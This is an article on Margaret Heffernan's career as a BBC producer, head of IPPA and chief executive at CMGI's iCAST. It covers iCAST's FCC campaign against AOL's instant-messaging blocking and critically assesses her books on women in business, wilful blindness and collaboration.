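# Margaret Heffernan: BBC producer, internet chief executive and author on uncertainty

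## Who is Margaret Heffernan, and what did she do before she ran internet companies?

Margaret Heffernan, born in Texas in 1955, is a businesswoman, broadcaster and author who lives in England. She produced radio and television for the BBC for about thirteen years, until around 1990, and then ran IPPA, the trade association of Britain's independent film and television producers. In 1994 she moved to the United States, where she worked on multimedia software before becoming chief executive of three internet companies in turn. The last was iCAST, an online entertainment business owned by the holding company CMGI. iCAST opened to the public in 2000. Her first book came out in 2004 and her seventh, *Embracing Uncertainty*, in 2025. The best known is *Wilful Blindness* (2011), about organisations that fail to see what they could and should have seen. She is a Professor of Practice at the University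 of Bath, a post that universities give for professional experience rather than academic research, and she chairs DACS, a non-profit that collects royalties for visual artists.

She spent her early childhood in Texas, grew up mostly in the Netherlands and studied at Cambridge. In *Margaret Heffernan*, a 2026 interview in The Irish Times, she recalled that she arrived at university wanting to be a theatre director but lacked the confidence to try.

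Three biographies say that Heffernan was "educated at Cambridge University", but none gives a college, a subject or a year. They are the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Margaret Heffernan*, the fullest of her biographies; Simon & Schuster's *Margaret Heffernan*, her publisher's page; and the biography dated June 2026 on Margaret Heffernan's website (2026). The three share so much wording that they amount to one source. The claim rests on her word, though nothing suggests it is false. Some accounts credit her with a Master of Arts, but that would add little even if it were documented, because Cambridge awards the degree to its own bachelors of arts a few years after they graduate, without further study.

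Heffernan's title of "Dr." appears to come from an honorary doctorate from Bath, which the Institute for New Economic Thinking dates to 2011. She appears as "Dr. Margaret Heffernan" on the *Biography* page of her website, which mentions no doctorate. *Margaret Heffernan*, a profile by the RSA, the London society for arts and commerce, includes both the title and the honorary degree. No biography lists a research doctorate. Readers who see "Dr." beside "Professor" could easily take her for a career academic.

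### Thirteen years at the BBC

Heffernan counts five years in BBC radio and eight in television. She repeated the total of thirteen in a 2020 interview with the Irish technology news site Silicon Republic, *Why women collaborating 'isn't a soft skill, it's a superpower'*, but she gives no starting or leaving date, so these have to be inferred. The BBC was still crediting her in July 1989, and IPPA, where she went next, had lost its independence by early 1992. Thirteen years at the BBC would therefore have begun between 1976 and 1979. She was born in 1955, so she would have been in her early twenties, about when a graduate would take a first job, which makes the figure at least plausible. Her television years would then have started in the early 1980s.

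Heffernan has said that she wrote, directed, produced and commissioned dozens of radio documentaries and dramas, but her biographies name none of them. She told The Irish Times that her maiden name was Windham, and the BBC's 1989 credits list her as "Margaret Windham Heffernan". A search for "Margaret Heffernan" will therefore miss some programmes, and the earliest credits may use only the surname Windham.

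A BBC producer was responsible for a programme. She found the subject or script, persuaded the controller of a channel or network to pay for it, hired the writer and performers, and had to deliver it on time, within budget and fit to broadcast. An interview on radio drama in Connected Histories of the BBC, an oral-history collection, covers how producers sold proposals to network controllers, how one controller used money to keep control, and the "above the line" costs charged to the producer's own budget. These were the cash costs of a particular programme, such as fees to actors and writers, as opposed to the studios and staff that the BBC had anyway. In television, a director was usually in charge of how the programme looked, while the producer controlled its content and cost. A series producer did the same job across a whole run, with a separate producer for each film.

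That division of labour limits what we can infer from her list of television programmes. She names three long-running BBC strands: *Timewatch*, on history; *Arena*, on the arts; and *Newsnight*, the late-evening current affairs programme. All three employed many producers. The BBC's listings show that an early edition of *Timewatch* had separate items on the Battle of the River Plate, bodyline bowling, the health of the unemployed in the 1930s and Louis XIV, so "making films for *Timewatch*" could mean anything from a short item to a full documentary. Her biographies are the only source for this part of her record, and they name no individual films for any of the strands.

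In its profile of Heffernan, the Institute for New Economic Thinking describes her as "one of the producers" of *Out of the Doll's House*, a documentary series on women's lives in the twentieth century. Angela Holdsworth was series producer for the eight films, with different producers working under her. According to the BBC's listings for two of the films, Sally Doganis produced the one on motherhood and Deborah Perkin produced the last, on campaigners for women's rights. Heffernan could have produced one of the other six, but neither listing confirms this. She left the series out of her 2026 biography.

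### The French Revolution season of 1989

The largest claim about television on Margaret Heffernan's website concerns a series about the French Revolution in thirteen parts, which she says she designed for the BBC and the American cable channel A&E and oversaw as executive producer. This work is much better documented in records from the time. BBC2 devoted a good part of July 1989 to the Revolution's bicentenary, and Heffernan worked on a lot of the programming.

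The channel showed a 55-minute spoof by the National Theatre of Brent on Sunday 9 July, a date given in British Comedy Guide's *TV schedule Sunday 9th July 1989* (1989). Patrick Barlow played Louis XVI, Jim Broadbent played his queen, and they enacted everything from the fall of the Bastille to the Terror. The BBC's *Revolution!* listing names Heffernan and George Faber as the producers. *Revolutionary Witness*, four monologues by the playwright Peter Barnes based on eyewitness accounts, followed over the four days before 14 July, according to *Revolutionary Witness (1989)*, a page on the title sequence from Ravensbourne, a London design university. In the third, Alan Rickman played Jacques Roux, a radical priest who organised food riots, according to the BBC's *Revolutionary Witness* listing.

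The BBC (1989) listings for 13 July name her twice. She produced the final monologue, in which Janet Suzman played Théroigne de Méricourt, a former courtesan who led the march on Versailles and ended up in an asylum. She was also series producer of four documentaries on themes of the Revolution. The last, which Alan Ereira wrote and produced, was about the failed Irish rising of 1798, the French invasion in its support and a short-lived republic that tried to unite Catholics and Protestants against English rule.

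Heffernan and Tim Marshall produced *The 1789 Show*, broadcast live the following night, according to the BBC's listing. The evening ran from a profile of the Eiffel Tower through the parade on the Champs-Élysées to a late discussion, led by Germaine Greer, of the Revolution's effect on the arts. *Newsnight* reported from Paris partway through, but these listings show no closer connection between Heffernan and that programme.

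So the season was real and she was central to it, but it is less clear that it was a thirteen-part series. One spoof, four monologues, four documentaries and one live evening make ten programmes, and that counts all four monologues as hers, although the listings credit her only with the last. The rest may come from *The French Revolution*, a docudrama that the BBC showed earlier the same month. In Ravensbourne's *The French Revolution (1989)*, the designer of its opening titles recalls working with a BBC producer, but does not name the producer or give the number of episodes. Three episodes would bring the total to thirteen. That is a guess, though the cast list in her own biography is consistent with it. The list includes Rickman, Suzman, Simon Callow and Alfred Molina, who performed the four monologues according to Teddington Theatre Club's *Revolutionary Witness*, and Broadbent, who was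 in the spoof. By "series" she evidently means the whole season, which a viewer in 1989 would have seen as several separate productions in quite different styles.

Two details remain unsupported, because the listings credit her only as producer or series producer, not as executive producer, and none of them includes A&E. The listings come from *Radio Times*, the BBC's programme magazine, so they record what the BBC planned to show, which could change on the night.

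According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking profile, the series "introduced" the British historian Simon Schama, along with Barnes, to British television. On her website, Heffernan makes the stronger claim that she was the first producer to put Schama on TV at all. Schama had reason to be on screen that summer, since *Citizens*, his narrative history of the Revolution, had just appeared. But his name is in none of the season's listings described here. He was also on American television in the same week. C-SPAN's *Citizens* (1989), an interview about the book, has an air date of 14 July. Heffernan could still have been first if he filmed something for her that aired earlier in the month, and the American interview doesn't affect the narrower claim about British television. Neither claim has a contemporary source. Her biography of June 2026 mentions the thirteen-part series but not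 Schama.

### IPPA and the independent producers

Heffernan traces her departure from the BBC to a lunch at which a boss asked her, "How are we going to get you to the top table?" She told Silicon Republic that until then she had never thought there was a top table, or thought much about power. She applied for a promotion, did not get it, believed that her sex was the reason, and decided to look around. She is the only source for this account, and she does not name the post or the boss. She described what she did next as her "first taste" of running a business, presumably at IPPA, the only organisation her biographies place between the BBC and America.

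The initials stood for Independent Programme Producers' Association, according to an article on women in film and television by the journalist Debbie Kruger. Its members belonged to a young industry. Until the early 1980s the BBC and the ITV companies made nearly all their own programmes, so television producers generally had to work for one of them. Channel 4, which opened in 1982, bought its programmes from outside, and small production companies grew up to supply it. The IBA, which regulated commercial broadcasting, wrote in *Television & Radio 1988* (1988) that the channel had "nurtured a new force in British broadcasting". The new companies still depended heavily on Channel 4, and they wanted the government to help them sell to the BBC and ITV. The campaign settled on a quota of a quarter of programmes.

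They got it in the 1990 Broadcasting Act, which introduced a 25 per cent quota for independent productions that became a statutory requirement in 1993, according to *Our History* by Pact, the body that now represents the sector. It is doubtful how much Heffernan contributed to this. She was still making programmes for the BBC in July 1989, and ministers had accepted the principle of the quota before then. She could have fought over the terms of the Act as it went through Parliament, but her biographies do not describe what she lobbied for. They quote the *Financial Times* calling IPPA "the most formidable lobbying organization in England", but give no date or article, so the compliment may well refer to the years before she arrived.

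Heffernan must have run IPPA for only a short time. Pact (the Producers Alliance for Cinema and Television) says it was founded on 4 July 1991, when several organisations merged. It does not name them, but IPPA was almost certainly one. Companies House's official register of the company's officers, *Independent Programme Producers Association Limited*, shows that two independent producers stepped down as directors in February 1992 and that Pact was a director by that August. That leaves roughly two years, perhaps two and a half, in which Heffernan could have run IPPA. Her absence from the register is only weak evidence that she did not, because the entries begin around 1992 and the manager of a trade association need not sit on its board. Her biographies are therefore the only evidence that she ran IPPA, and of how she ran it. They do not cover the two years or more between IPPA's absorption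 into Pact and her departure for America.

### Massachusetts and multimedia

Heffernan moved in 1994 after her husband got a job at Harvard. She had no job of her own when she arrived, and she cites the move as evidence that her career was "very unplanned". She says she first worked on public affairs campaigns in Massachusetts. This was much the same work as IPPA's, persuading officials and the public on behalf of a client. She doesn't name the clients or the causes.

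The rest of her work was with software companies that wanted to get into multimedia. In the mid-1990s, multimedia mostly meant CD-ROMs, which combined text, sound, pictures and short videos and let the user choose a path through them. Software companies could write the code but had less practice at commissioning scripts, directing presenters and editing footage to a budget. Television producers did this work routinely, which may be why the companies hired her.

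Heffernan's biographies differ on whom she developed products with. The longer ones list Peter Lynch, the fund manager who made his name at Fidelity in Boston; Tom Peters, the management writer; Standard & Poor's, the credit-rating firm; and The Learning Company, which made educational software. The *Biography* page on her website replaces Lynch and Peters with Intuit, the maker of the home-accounting program Quicken. The two lists are compatible, since a software company could have published a disc with Lynch or Peters as its presenter, but she gives no titles or release dates that would show which product belonged to whom. She also does not say whether she was an employee, a contractor or the head of her own firm. This period has the least outside evidence of any in her career. It ended, at a date she does not give, when she became chief executive of InfoMation Corporation, the first of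 her three such posts.

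## What happened at the internet companies she ran?

All three American companies that Heffernan ran belonged to CMGI, of Andover, Massachusetts. CMGI started some internet firms, bought others and took minority stakes in many more through its venture funds. In 2000 its majority-owned subsidiaries included the search engine AltaVista, an online auction house and a business that packed and shipped software. CMGI's *Form 10-K* (2000), its annual report for that year, described a strategy of selling some investments, or letting subsidiaries sell minority stakes to outsiders, partly to pay for the growth of the rest.

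CMGI's *Form 10-Q* (1999) shows how this worked in the nine months to April 1999. CMGI had revenue of $120 million and an operating loss of $75 million. It still reported a pre-tax profit of $55 million, because it booked gains of $144 million on its holdings in other internet firms. For example, starting in 1997, it invested $4.5 million in a start-up called Sage Enterprises. Amazon bought Sage with its own shares in 1998, which gave CMGI a gain of $19 million.

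Some of these gains existed only on paper. When the web-hosting company GeoCities sold shares to the public, the book value of CMGI's stake went up and CMGI recorded the increase as a gain, though it had sold nothing. But CMGI also raised $80 million in cash by selling shares in Amazon and the search company Lycos, more than the $62 million its operations used. A subsidiary could therefore lose money for years, as long as investors kept paying high prices for internet shares.

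### InfoMation and ZineZone

Little information survives about the first two companies. InfoMation sold products that filtered, shared and published information inside large companies to help employees overloaded with it, according to a press release from Intel (1997). Intel was then buying 4.9 per cent of CMGI, which still listed InfoMation among its majority-owned subsidiaries at the end of July 1998.

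ZineZone was not on that list, so CMGI must have started or acquired it later, or given the name to a company it already owned. Merryck & Co., the firm through which Heffernan mentors executives, describes all three of her American companies as internet software businesses, a label too broad to show much about what ZineZone sold. She had moved to iCAST before February 2000, so she probably ran ZineZone for a year and a half at most.

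### The rise and closure of iCAST

CMGI began iCAST in early 1999 and chose Neil Braun, a former NBC executive, to build it. He left before the launch after a dispute with David Wetherell, CMGI's chairman and chief executive, according to Streaming Media's *CMGI Exits Entertainment Business, Will Sell iCAST*. The two sides were still in litigation in November 2000. Heffernan, who was running another CMGI company, replaced Braun. An iCAST spokesperson later said his departure had delayed the site by many months. The delay hurt iCAST because the site opened only weeks before internet shares peaked in March 2000.

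iCAST expanded by acquisition before it had a public website. In September 1999 CMGI bought Sony's music merchandising business and put it under iCAST as Signatures Network. Webster (2000) reported in *CMGI Acquires Green Witch; Combines Open Source, Streaming Media Leader With iCAST* that CMGI also bought Green Witch, an internet radio broadcaster, for iCAST in January 2000. Green Witch's stations ran on Icecast, a program for streaming music over the internet whose source code anyone could use and change. Its programmers later released Vorbis, a method of compressing audio that developers could use without paying royalties.

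When the site opened in February 2000, it offered film previews, music, and audio and video from its users. Its most unusual product was the iCASTER, a media player that combined MP3 playback, streaming, chat and instant messaging. The instant messaging feature soon led to the dispute with AOL described below.

In August iCAST sold assets of its subsidiary Magnitude Network, which provided streaming for more than 100 radio stations, for shares and warrants in the buyer. According to Jessop (2000), in *GlobalMedia.com Grabs Assets from CMGI*, Heffernan said the sale would let iCAST concentrate on internet-only radio. iCAST relaunched its site the same month with more music.

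In early September CMGI announced that it would cut its operating companies from 17 to between five and ten. A week later, seven months after opening, iCAST laid off about 30 people. Its head of public relations, Stu Zakim, told Streaming Media that this was "truly streamlining" and not a sign of trouble, and that the staff had recently grown from 50 to more than 250 (*iCast Streamlines, Cuts 30 Jobs*).

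On 13 November CMGI said that it would sell iCAST or close it on 31 January 2001. Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation had reportedly been in talks, but they led only to a possible marketing alliance. iCAST employed about 200 people, according to InternetNews' *CMGI Will Sell or Close iCast, 1stUp.com*. Streaming Media reported lower numbers, with about 70 people losing their jobs in Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York and about 50 staying at the headquarters in Woburn, Massachusetts, to keep the site going. The larger figure may include employees of Signatures Network, which CMGI kept.

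Some reports of iCAST's closure mention a charge of as much as $90 million, the total CMGI expected to write off over two quarters ($8 million to $10 million in the first and $75 million to $80 million in the second). InternetNews reported that this total also covered the internet access company 1stUp.com and restructuring at the advertising firm Engage, which had laid off 175 people. CMGI did not say how much of it was for iCAST.

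Wetherell said iCAST needed too much capital and was several years away from a profit. iCAST's spokesman, Bill Golden, gave similar reasons and added that advertising sales were "just not enough". CMGI was also less able to wait than before. Its shares closed that day at $14.50, down from a high of $163.50 within the previous year. Pollack (2000), in *ICAST A THING OF THE PAST?*, relayed The Wall Street Journal's explanation that the subsidiaries were losing money and CMGI could no longer cover the losses as easily by selling shares in its start-ups.

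The business might have failed under any owner. Braun had said in July that building an entertainment site that people would visit for its content was "very, very hard" and that most who tried would lose money. He was hardly neutral, since he was in litigation with CMGI and now ran a company that supplied video to other people's sites. But two other well-known online entertainment companies, DEN and Pseudo, had also failed by then. These facts don't show how well Heffernan managed iCAST. She inherited a late start and a costly plan, but the staff grew fivefold while she ran it.

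The industry thought well of Margaret Heffernan at the time, at least according to her website. *Silicon Alley Reporter* put her among the internet's top 100 people in 1999, before iCAST had opened to the public. *Streaming Media* magazine included her in a top 25 and *The Hollywood Reporter* in its top 100 media executives, though her biography gives no year for either.

### The fight with AOL

In 2000, most instant messaging services did not let users see whether people on other services were online or exchange messages with them. AOL, then the world's largest internet provider, had by far the most instant messaging users. iCAST advertised that the iCASTER could reach AOL's users anyway, through software from Tribal Voice, another CMGI company.

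AOL blocked it within days of the player's release in early March. Golden said that Tribal Voice had used a protocol AOL published in 1998 and had never had trouble with it before, according to InternetNews' *iCAST Latest Victim of AOL’s Messaging Skirmish*. AOL had since taken the protocol off its website. But iCAST could not have been very surprised, because Microsoft had tried to connect its messaging service to AOL's the previous July and had given up in November after AOL repeatedly blocked it.

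AOL had meanwhile agreed to merge with Time Warner, which gave iCAST an opportunity. Time Warner's cable systems depended on licences from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator. To transfer those licences, the companies had to convince the FCC that the merger served the public interest, and the FCC could attach conditions.

iCAST made its filing on 25 April 2000. It asked the government to make sure, before approving the merger, that AOL kept its promises to support open messaging and worked with the industry on a common standard. Without action, it argued, competition and innovation would be severely limited. It also objected to AOL's wish that rivals should take licences from AOL. "Bullies are bullies and getting bigger rarely makes them more responsible," Heffernan said, as Olavsrud (2000), in *iCAST Calls on FCC to Open Instant Messaging*,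 reported. Tribal Voice sent the FCC its own comments.

Gloria Tristani, one of the FCC's five commissioners, set out the economic argument in her *Separate Statement of Commissioner Gloria Tristani*. If several services are of similar size, each gains by connecting to the rest, because its users can reach more people. If one service already has most of the users, it loses little by cutting the others off, but the users of the small services lose a lot, so many of them switch to the big one and make it bigger still. Eventually the market "tips", and the leader stays ahead because of its size, whether or not its product is the best. Tristani thought that text messaging had already tipped towards AOL, but the FCC as a whole declined to say whether it had.

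In June, AOL told the FCC that letting outsiders into its servers would endanger the security and privacy of its 23 million members and 50 million messaging users. It said e-mail suffered from spam and viruses because its designers had been less careful. According to InternetNews' *AOL: Instant Messaging Interoperability is a Non-Issue*, AOL also pointed out that it had given free licences to more than a dozen companies, and that anyone could install several messaging programs at no cost. AOL had just sent a design for a common system to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. An executive at Odigo, another rival that AOL was blocking, dismissed the design as an outline without a timetable. At an FCC hearing in July, AOL said the necessary protocols would not be ready before July 2001.

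Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defended AOL on different grounds in *An Instant Message to AOL's Competitors* (2000). He argued that AOL had built its network by offering something people chose to download, and that its rivals wanted regulators to hand them customers they had not won. He also argued that forced access would remove the rivals' reason to invent anything better. Crews allowed that the security argument might have some truth, but he called it excuse-making and thought AOL should assert its right to keep others out. He expected AOL to open up voluntarily if it faced a real competitive threat.

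He was right that the campaigners had a commercial interest. Tribal Voice was the main manager of Free IM, the coalition he was criticising. CMGI owned Tribal Voice, iCAST and AltaVista, which had joined Microsoft and others in asking Congress to look into the blocking.

The public campaign was called "Tear Down the Wall". Edelman, the public relations agency that ran it, gave an unusually frank account of its methods in The Holmes Report, a trade publication. One of its three strategies was to "create the impression of the world versus AOL". The agency held a workshop to find the slogan, put it on buttons and stickers, and set up an online petition. It also sent regulators a filing about once a week, briefed journalists before hearings and leaked testimony to them. Edelman helped to form Free IM and a second coalition, IMUnified, which included Microsoft, Yahoo! and AT&T. Consumers Union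 and the National Association for the Deaf supported the campaign, which made it look less like a dispute between companies. Edelman counted 1,400 press mentions of instant messaging. According to Margaret Heffernan's website, the campaign won a Silver SABRE award for public relations in 2001. The website calls it "her" campaign, which is fair if it means that she led one of the two companies paying for it and spoke for it in public.

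On 5 September 2000 Heffernan and Ross Bagully, the head of Tribal Voice, sent the FCC a white paper, *IM Interoperability: The Need for Minimum Safeguards*. Tristani's use of it is the clearest sign that their arguments reached a decision-maker. She cited the paper for the scale of AOL's messaging traffic. She also cited a white paper filed the same day, evidently the same one, when she argued that AOL had switched its strategy from openness to blocking, and she inferred that it had done so for business rather than technical reasons. Edelman treated the FCC's eventual ruling as a tribute to "the media storm we started". But Disney and BellSouth were also pressing the FCC about AOL, so nobody can say how much iCAST's effort added.

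### What the FCC required

The FCC approved the merger in January 2001 with a condition on messaging that was much narrower than iCAST had wanted. Under the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2001), the merged company could not offer new messaging services with one-way or two-way streaming video over its own broadband lines, if they used its database of users' names and online presence, until it met one of three tests:

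1. It had put into practice a standard from the IETF or another recognised body that let its servers exchange messages and presence information with those of rivals.
2. It had signed a contract for the same kind of connection with one significant competitor before launching the video service, and signed two more within 180 days. It also had to negotiate in good faith with any other provider that asked.
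3. It could show, by clear and convincing evidence, that circumstances had changed enough to make the condition unnecessary. If it relied on market share, it had to show that it had not been dominant for at least four months in a row.

The condition did not apply to AOL's existing messaging services or to ordinary upgrades of them. AOL had to report on its progress towards interoperability every 180 days, but it could keep blocking text messages from programs like the iCASTER. It could also avoid the three tests by not offering the video service. Tristani had wanted a compulsory open standard by a fixed date. She voted for the condition as the best available, but complained that the second test might only spread AOL's private code to more companies. The FCC published the order on 22 January 2001, nine days before CMGI's deadline for selling or closing iCAST.

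The condition was due to expire after five years, but the FCC lifted it early, adopting the decision on 31 July 2003 and publishing it on 20 August. The vote was three to two, according to the Associated Press' *FCC to allow AOL to add video features to instant messaging software* (2003). AOL had used the third test. Its share of messaging users had fallen from 75 per cent in March 2000 to 58.5 per cent in February 2003, while Microsoft and Yahoo! had grown and were already offering video, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003). The two dissenting commissioners said that AOL's share had "eroded slightly" and that this did not meet the standard of proof.

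These figures count against the warning in iCAST's filing. Most of the fall in AOL's share came before December 2000, while AOL was still shutting rivals out and no condition was yet in force. BellSouth objected that the rivals' numbers were inflated because many people used two services, since they could not write from one to the other. The FCC answered that people who could use two services were not locked into either. But the rivals that did well were two of the largest companies on the internet, so their success is weak evidence that a firm like Tribal Voice could have competed. Crews's forecast had not come true either, as by mid-2003 AOL had only agreed with Microsoft to explore ways of connecting their networks.

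### Half the pay of her male peers

Heffernan has often argued that companies undervalue women, and she uses her own pay at CMGI as an example. In The Irish Times' *The ongoing struggle to bridge the gender pay gap*, she said that she was the only woman among the group's chief executives when she found that she earned half as much as the men. The parent company was publicly traded, so it had to publish its senior managers' salaries, including those of some of her peers. She wrote a long, angry e-mail to the chairman, cut it to one sentence saying that she was shocked and disappointed, and sent that. He doubled her salary the next day.

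The Irish Times places this at iCAST. She told Silicon Republic that it happened at her "second business in the US", which would be ZineZone in the order her biographies give. She may count InfoMation and ZineZone as one business, which would make iCAST the second. But she also said that she had built the company from scratch and hired everyone in it, which is an odd description of iCAST, since CMGI had first given it to Braun. The two versions otherwise agree. The story is plausible, because CMGI published its top executives' pay each year in a statement to shareholders, but she is its only source. She told Silicon Republic that the worst part was deciding what she would do if nothing changed, because she did not want to leave and did not think she could accept it.

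### The "five businesses"

Some of Heffernan's biographies say that she has been chief executive of five businesses. Three are InfoMation, ZineZone and iCAST. Merryck & Co. lists the other two as IPPA and "Marlin Consulting", both in Britain. An author biography on the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap gives the same list, but with Marlin Gas Trading Ltd in place of Marlin Consulting. The two Marlin names probably refer to one company, or to two companies under the same owner, because counting them separately would make six businesses.

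Neither biography gives dates for Marlin or explains how a television producer came to work in the gas trade. She was most likely there between IPPA and her move to America. The PaperBackSwap biography refers to her "running her own businesses", which hardly describes the other four, since IPPA answered to its members and CMGI controlled the three internet companies. Only Marlin could have been hers, but its ownership is unknown.

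## What do her books up to 2016 argue, and what else was she doing?

Heffernan's first subject as an author was women's careers. In 2002 she wrote an article for the business magazine *Fast Company* because she sensed that something was wrong with them, and she asked women to send her their experiences. According to Escape from Corporate America, she received many emails from all over America, and her book *The Naked Truth* (2004) grew out of them.

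Heffernan's *The Naked Truth* (2004) combines her own stories with those of 63 career women. It argues that women work differently from men, in companies that men built and still control, and that they are creating a better kind of business. According to Philstar's *Calling all fabulous women!* (2006), she says colleagues tend to stereotype a working woman as a "bitch", a "geisha", a "guy" or invisible. She also discusses pay discrimination, which she had experienced at CMGI.

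The evidence in *The Naked Truth* is testimony, much of it given under pseudonyms. Women with a grievance were more likely to answer her appeal, so the book can show what such treatment is like but not how common it is. The Publishers Weekly reviewer found nothing new in it but thought she set out the frustrations "succinctly and sympathetically".

Her second book, *How She Does It* (2007), is about women who left their jobs to start companies, often because their employers had not listened to them. Penguin reissued it in paperback as *Women on Top*. Heffernan interviewed hundreds of owners and concluded that they succeed by collaborating, asking for help and holding to their values. She felt "queasy" that her results confirmed stereotypes about the sexes, according to Publishers Weekly's *How She Does It* (2006).

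Heffernan gives the example of Carol Vallone, who ran a company that made software for putting university courses online. Vallone saw that a competitor, WebCT, already had the customers, so she dropped her own product and merged with WebCT. Her staff held a memorial service for the software, with readings and a eulogy. She then sent technical teams back and forth between Boston and Vancouver to prevent a turf war. Heffernan credits the merger's success to Vallone's willingness to face employees' emotions.

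Joan Oleck, who reviewed the book for Bloomberg, enjoyed the interviews but objected that Heffernan "promotes stereotypes". Heffernan writes that women-run companies grow at three times the average rate, but Oleck's version of the figure could mean that the number of such companies was rising quickly, not that each company was growing quickly. Heffernan also talked mainly to successful owners, so she could not tell whether owners who failed had behaved the same way.

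### Wilful blindness

The women in the first two books had often told their employers things the employers did not want to hear. In *Wilful Blindness* (2011), Heffernan asks why organisations don't listen, whoever is speaking. The banking crisis and the Catholic Church's crisis in Ireland largely inspired the book, according to PiCapital's *Wilful blindness* (2019).

The term comes from the law. Many crimes require the defendant to have known something, so without a further rule, a courier who suspected that a suitcase contained drugs, for example, could escape conviction by never opening it. Heffernan takes the idea from the trial of Enron's former leaders, where the judge applied it. According to the publisher's description of the American edition, *Willful Blindness*, people are responsible if they "could have known, and should have known" something that they strove not to see.

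That is looser than the legal test. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a patent case decided a few months after the book came out, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Someone who merely should have known is negligent, a lesser fault.

Heffernan asks what makes people in general fail to see, whereas a court asks whether a particular defendant avoided a particular fact. Most of her causes involve no decision to look away. The brain cannot take in everything, so it filters, and love, ideology, fear and the impulses to obey and conform affect what gets through. People notice even less when they are overloaded or exhausted, and money gives them a reason to keep quiet. Inside an organisation these pressures act on many people at once, and management can make them worse through the hours, targets and pay it sets.

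One of her examples is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people in March 2005. The plant had been through rounds of cost-cutting, and Heffernan argues that many of its operators were too tired to see critical warning signs. The operator at the control board that day had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. She says a tired brain uses so much effort to stay awake that it has less left for higher-order thinking. She cites research that found medical interns who worked 24 hours at a stretch were 61 per cent more likely to stab themselves with a needle or scalpel and 168 per cent more likely to crash a car.

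Fatigue was only one cause of the accident at Texas City, where a faulty gauge also misled the operators and an alarm failed to sound. "Wilful" is also an odd word for the man at the control board, who was not trying to avoid anything. It suits the managers better, because they could have found out what a month without a day off does to people but kept the schedule anyway. Heffernan adds to the legal idea by placing the choice in the decisions that set up the accident rather than at the moment it happened. But a court would probably call the managers' fault negligence unless they suspected the danger and avoided confirming it.

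She also extends the argument from safety to morality. Ivan Frederick, a sergeant who went to prison for abusing inmates at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, had also been working 12-hour shifts with few days off. Heffernan suggests that he and his colleagues were too exhausted to have "any moral sensibility left". This is a much bigger claim than her claim about needles and car crashes, and the intern research does little to support it.

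### Were the failures obvious at the time?

The Texas City explosion seems predictable partly because we know it happened. Plenty of other plants must have cut costs and overworked their operators without exploding, but people don't write about them. A book that picks its cases because they ended badly cannot show how often the same warning signs appear and no disaster follows.

People also have to ignore most of what they could notice. The Financial Times' reviewer of *Wilful Blindness* was irritated by its subtitle, *Why We Ignore the Obvious at Our Peril*, because ignorance is "the ugly but necessary handmaiden of focus". Heffernan partly agrees, writing that not seeing a neighbour's squalor or the spot on a silk tie makes social life easier. But if some blindness is useful, a manager needs a way to recognise the dangerous kind before anything goes wrong.

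Heffernan answers that some people did see the danger beforehand. Her chapter named after Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed, is about whistleblowers such as Sherron Watkins at Enron, Cynthia Cooper at WorldCom and Coleen Rowley, who exposed the FBI's failure to act on warnings before the September 11 attacks. In cases like these, insiders noticed the warning signs at the time, so the signs were visible without hindsight.

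This is a good reply for the cases she chose, but to decide how an executive should treat the next warning, we would also need to know how many equally worried employees turned out to be wrong. She helps a little by describing whistleblowers as conformists and loyalists who only slowly become sceptical of authority. If that is right, a complaint from one of them should carry more weight than one from someone who objects to everything.

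Nancy Koehn, a historian who reviewed the book for The New York Times, liked it but wanted its examples to go deeper. She thought the argument about money was potentially powerful but rested on "ad hoc data", and that more structured evidence would have strengthened it. The intern research is the kind of evidence she meant, because it compares people by the hours they worked rather than by whether a catastrophe followed. But it shows that tired people make mistakes, not that organisations avoid unwelcome facts.

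Max Bazerman of Harvard has written about "motivated blindness", the failure to notice other people's unethical behaviour when noticing is against our interests. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Seeing what leaders miss* (2014), he applies the idea to the Catholic Church, Bernard Madoff's fraud and the 2008 financial crisis. It is reassuring that a behavioural psychologist reached a similar idea, but he and Heffernan use several of the same disasters, so his cases don't resolve the objection either.

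Her remedies hold up better, because a company can adopt them without knowing which warning is right. She recommends ending cultures that reward long hours, seeking out people who disagree, questioning the role of obedience and teaching critical thinking. Koehn found this part of the book rather brief, and the 2019 edition added a section on whistleblowers, antidotes and prevention. It also added cases including Grenfell Tower, Harvey Weinstein, Volkswagen, Brexit and Trump. PiCapital presented these in its announcement as further proof of the thesis, but more cases chosen after the event can't prove it. Brexit and Trump are especially odd choices, since many voters wanted those results.

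The book made the shortlist for the 2011 *Financial Times* and Goldman Sachs business book award, though Heffernan's page for it gives the year as 2012. According to her website, the newspaper later called it one of the most important business books of the decade. She also writes for the paper.

### Competition, coffee breaks and utopias

Heffernan had praised women business owners for preferring collaboration to competition. In *A Bigger Prize* (2014), she recommends collaboration to everyone, arguing that competition regularly produces results nobody wants, such as cheating, secrecy and waste. She again draws on published research and interviews, this time with scientists, musicians, athletes and executives, and returns to the clothing company Eileen Fisher, an example in *How She Does It*.

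Her best-known example is an experiment in which Purdue University researchers bred from the most productive hens to see whether they would get a line of super-chickens. As Karen Dillon retells it in strategy+business' *The Downside of Competition*, the birds pecked each other, often to death, and the survivors' productivity fell over the generations, while an ordinary flock became more productive. Dillon compares this with "stack ranking" at Microsoft, which graded employees against one another until 2013. Strong developers avoided working together because a talented colleague could push them down the ranking.

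The retelling omits that William Muir, the Purdue geneticist behind the research, bred his successful line of hens from the cages that laid the most eggs as a group, rather than leaving the line alone. His results are a good argument for Heffernan's advice that managers reward teams instead of stars, but they are a poor argument against competition, because the cages were competing to supply the next generation.

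Reviewers mostly accepted her diagnosis. Edwards, reviewing *A Bigger Prize* (2016) in a project management journal, called it "powerfully persuasive stuff". Dillon was also persuaded but thought her advice was weaker, because Heffernan had trouble finding as many successful collaborative companies as destructive competitive ones and admitted that there was no blueprint for creating collaborative ones. Damian Whitworth, in The Times, suspected that she overstated how competitive modern life is and underplayed how much people already cooperate. That seems fair, since most work in any company depends on cooperation that nobody notices, and anyone looking for rivalry will find a lot of it.

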